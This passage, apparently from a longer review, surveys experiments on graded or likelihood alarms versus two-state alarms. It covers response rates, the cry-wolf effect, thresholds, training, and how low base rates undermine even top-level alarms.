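Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this kind of alarm in 1988. Participants did a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers, and judged whether the numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. An automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, using colours in one version and synthetic speech in another. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks, that people use the likelihood in their decisions, and that the extra information need not add to their load. According to Wickens and Colcombe, showing the likelihood had no effect on tracking, but it improved judgments of the numbers when tracking was hard. The experiment had only four participants, so it could show that the idea was workable but not how large the benefit was.

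Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots gained little from graded alerts. In the graded display, an amber border or the words "traffic traffic" marked aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, on either side of the limit for a conflict. About half of these middle-level alerts were true. In the first experiment, the pilots' tracking error was about 7% higher with graded alerts than with two-state ones. They responded faster with graded alerts when the tracking was stable, but more slowly when it was unstable. In the second experiment, which had the lower threshold, graded alerts made pilots worse at telling conflicts from harmless aircraft when tracking was unstable. Colcombe concluded that grading did not make up for the disadvantages of a lower threshold.

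These pilots had little to gain from graded alerts, because more than 70% of the two-state alerts were already true. Middle-level alerts were true half the time, so pilots also had good reason to look at them. The extra level therefore gave pilots more to interpret without preventing many interruptions.

In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) had thirty students track a target and manage fuel pumps while an alarm system monitored two engines. A problem was present in 1% of the seconds monitored, and only 18 of the 100 alarms in each half-hour session were true. In the graded version, 14 of the 16 top-level alarms were true, as were 4 of the other 84. Each student used both versions, and the experimenters told them how often each kind of alarm was true.

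To respond, a student turned to a second screen and opened a page of engine readings. With the two-state alarm, students did this for 56% of true alarms and 54% of false ones, as expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. With the graded alarm, they responded to 80% of true alarms and 27% of false ones. The improvement for true alarms was larger when the other tasks were harder.

Under the scoring rules, students could earn about twice as many points with the graded alarm as with the two-state alarm. A student who responded to a true alarm and fixed the problem gained three points, and one who ignored it lost three. Ignoring a false alarm earned one point, while opening the readings and cancelling earned nothing. Responding was therefore worthwhile if an alarm was more than about 14% likely to be true. The two-state alarm was 18% likely to be true, so the best strategy was to respond every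 time, for 54 points. With the graded alarm, the best strategy was to respond only to the top level, for 110 points. Assuming the students always read the engine data correctly, their actual response rates would have earned them about 44 points with the two-state alarm and 92 with the graded one.

*Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) directly compared common and rare problems, using a similar task and 40 students. When 10% of alarms were true, graded alarms raised the students' accuracy from 0.51 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 means they responded to true and false alarms alike. When 90% were true, accuracy was 0.50 with either type of alarm, because the students responded to almost every alarm.

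When alarms were mostly false, grading them also made the students respond more alike. Their tendency to respond was almost the same on average with both kinds of alarm, but it varied about three times as much from student to student with the two-state alarm. A supervisor could therefore better predict how any one operator would respond to a graded alarm.

### More levels, or a higher threshold

In a 2014 experiment published in *Human Factors*, Wiczorek and Manzey tested graded alarms in the simulated chemical plant, where 30% of the containers were now faulty. They compared a two-state alarm, which was true 43% of the time, with a graded version that split the same alarms into top-level alarms (88% true) and warnings (29% true). When people couldn't check, they responded to about 70% of the two-state alarms. With the graded version, they responded to 99% of the top-level alarms and 31%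 of the warnings, made fewer wrong decisions, and completed more chemical orders, their other task. When people could check, both groups made few mistakes, but the graded group still completed more orders because it obeyed most top-level alarms without checking.

The same year, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, added a version with four levels, counting the green light as one. Their 44 students couldn't check, and saw these alarms over 100 containers:

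| Version | Level | PPV | Alarms | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | Alarm | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three-level | Alarm | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Warning | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four-level | Alarm | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Upper warning | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Lower warning | 18% | 34 | 1 |

The students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two states, and fewer still with four. If they couldn't tell true from false alarms within a level, these response rates imply about 22 needless repairs with the two-state alarm, 11 with three levels and nine with four. Ignored true alarms would have fallen less, from about 13 with two states to 12 with three levels and nine with four. Wiczorek and colleagues found a reliable reduction only in needless repairs, so their results don't support adding levels to prevent misses.

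This time, grading did not help with the chemical orders. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that their two-state group responded to fewer alarms than the earlier two-state group had, so grading could save less time.

They also noticed that the four-level group treated most upper warnings like alarms and nearly all lower warnings like a green light. If people reduce four levels to two, a plain two-state alarm with a higher threshold should work as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this in *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (2019) by adding such an alarm to the other three. It sounded only when the four-level version would have given an alarm or an upper warning, so 69% of its alarms were true.

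The alarm with the higher threshold produced the best results. Everyone who had it responded to every alarm. On its own, this version of the detector missed about seven of the 30 faulty containers, compared with about one for the other versions, but people and detector together missed reliably fewer than with any other version. The four-level alarm was better overall than the two-state alarm with the low threshold, but the three-level alarm was not reliably better. The four groups completed about the same number of orders.

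The scoring favoured this result, because a miss and a needless repair each lost two points. With equal penalties, people should respond to an alarm only if it is more than 50% likely to be true, and the higher threshold divided the alarms at that point. The lower warnings gave the students no useful choice. If a miss were instead penalised nine times as heavily as a needless repair, even an alarm with a 10% chance of being true would deserve a response. Someone who obeyed every alarm would then lose the equivalent of about 74 needless repairs with the higher threshold and 48 with the lower one. The experiment didn't test whether people would obey every low-threshold alarm.

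Zirk and colleagues doubt that designers would build a detector that misses more events, because the designers could be held responsible for the misses. They therefore see the four-level alarm as a good compromise. They make an exception for hospitals, where a patient's condition often worsens gradually, so a higher threshold may delay an alarm but not prevent it.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested graded advice with 18 graduate students who could also look at the X-ray image of each bag, unlike the plant students, who had only a coloured light. The four messages were "Danger", "Warning", "Possible safe" and "Safe", so the detector graded its negative results too. When the detector was right 70% or 80% of the time, the students did about equally well with graded and two-state advice. When it was right 90% of the time, they did worse with graded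 advice than with two-state advice, and worse than the detector alone (a d′ of 1.87, against 2.56). The cause is hard to identify, because only six people used the most accurate detector and it gave one of the two uncertain messages for just 16 images in 100. Those messages may have led people to overrule a detector that was better than they were.

### Real events at the lowest level

The main objection to graded alarms is that people will learn to ignore the lowest level, which includes some real events. According to Bustamante and Bliss, researchers have worried since the 1988 study that likelihood displays could make pilots less responsive and so endanger flights.

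People do ignore the lowest level. Ten of the 14 students with Zirk's four-level alarm ignored at least 90% of the lower warnings. Bustamante and Bliss don't report responses by level, but their totals imply that students responded to about 96% of top-level alarms and 25% of the rest. At those rates, the students would have ignored about three of the four real problems at the lower level and fewer than one of the 14 at the top level. At the two-state response rate, they would have ignored about two of the four and about six of the 14. Overall, ignored problems fell from about eight to between three and four.

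Whether grading increases misses therefore depends on how often operators responded before it was introduced. In the example with 100 alarms, operators who respond to every top-level alarm and 10% of the others ignore 5.4 of the 20 real events. With the two-state alarm, they would have to respond to 73% of alarms to ignore as few. Grading should reduce misses where the cry-wolf effect is already strong. It could increase them among airline crews who reliably obey an order to respond to every collision warning, because a label such as "possible" gives them a reason to make exceptions.

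The share of real events at the lowest level also matters, and the designer controls it by choosing where to put the upper threshold. In Bustamante and Bliss's system, 22% of the true alarms were at the lower level. In the three-level version of the plant alarm, 15 of the 29 true alarms (52%) were warnings.

Ignoring a warning can also leave the operator without information about other problems. In Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012), *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, 60 students watched for a broken steam line and then for a ruptured tube in a steam generator. If both faults were present, the readings for the second could be misleading. Graded alarms helped students diagnose both faults, but students tended not to respond to the "Warning" level, so they looked at the readings less often. When the first fault had a graded alarm and the second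 had a two-state alarm, they often failed to find out whether the steam line was broken, which made the second alarm harder to judge.

These sessions lasted an hour or two at most. Responses to the lowest level could fall further over months of work.

### Telling people the odds and training them

A simpler remedy is to tell operators how often the alarm is right, without changing the alarm itself. This may correct a wrong belief about its reliability, but it doesn't help them tell which alarms are true. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students who knew that 43% of the two-state alarms were true still responded to 38 out of 68. Ignoring them all would have been slightly better. Bustamante and Bliss's students also knew how often their two-state alarm was right, and they responded to about half of the alarms when the scoring favoured responding to all. Neither experiment had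 an uninformed group, so the information may have helped somewhat, but it didn't lead people to the best strategy. Bustamante and Bliss describe an earlier study, by Bliss, Jeans and Prioux (1996), in which people with an unreliable alarm benefited most from extra information for judging individual alarms.

Training can help operators judge how likely an alarm is to be true if false alarms follow a pattern. An operator might learn, for example, that a true alarm follows a sensor's first signal after one interval and a false alarm after another. *Training time estimation to improve alarm reactions* reports an attempt to teach this to 56 undergraduates over five sessions. One group only practised, a second also got feedback, and a third got feedback and cues for dividing the interval into shorter parts. The groups did not differ in how much their judgment of intervals improved or in how well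 they responded to alarms. Participants mostly went by the reliability that the experimenters had stated.

That comparison was between kinds of training, so it doesn't show that training is useless, and the paper cites earlier research in which training helped. Still, graded alarms have stronger results, at least when most alarms are false, and they don't require the operator to notice or remember a pattern. Training makes more sense where the pattern is easy to see, as with the West African conflict alerts in which an aircraft appeared to be colliding with its own duplicate.

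### When even the top level is mostly false

Adding levels doesn't change the base rate. The table takes the hit and false alarm rates from Bustamante and Bliss's experiment and applies them to rarer problems:

| Share of seconds with a problem | PPV of all alarms | PPV of top level | PPV of lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (as tested) | 18% | 88% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 41% | 0.5% |
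| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 6.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

The top level in the experiment was a red circle with the word "DANGER". At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 6.5% of those signals would be true, which is less than an operator who sees the word expects. Operators would have good reason to stop believing it, and the cry-wolf effect would return at the level meant to avoid it. The levels would still rank alarms usefully, as risk scores do for cybersecurity alerts.

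The designer could raise the upper threshold until half of the top-level alarms were true. If the evidence follows two bell curves and the detector is as sensitive as the one in the experiment (a d′ of about 4), only about 54% of real events would then reach the top level. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, about 29% would. To raise that share while keeping half of the top-level alarms true, the designer would need a more sensitive detector or a second stage that uses different evidence, such as an AI system that investigates alerts first.

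Operators would face a difficult choice even with the very good detector in the worked example at the start. If its higher threshold marked the top level, that level would contain 162 of the 10,098 alarms, half of them true. The other 9,936 alarms would include 18 real events, or one in 552. Operators would have to either ignore the lower level and miss those 18 events or respond to it and face 9,918 of the original 9,999 false alarms.
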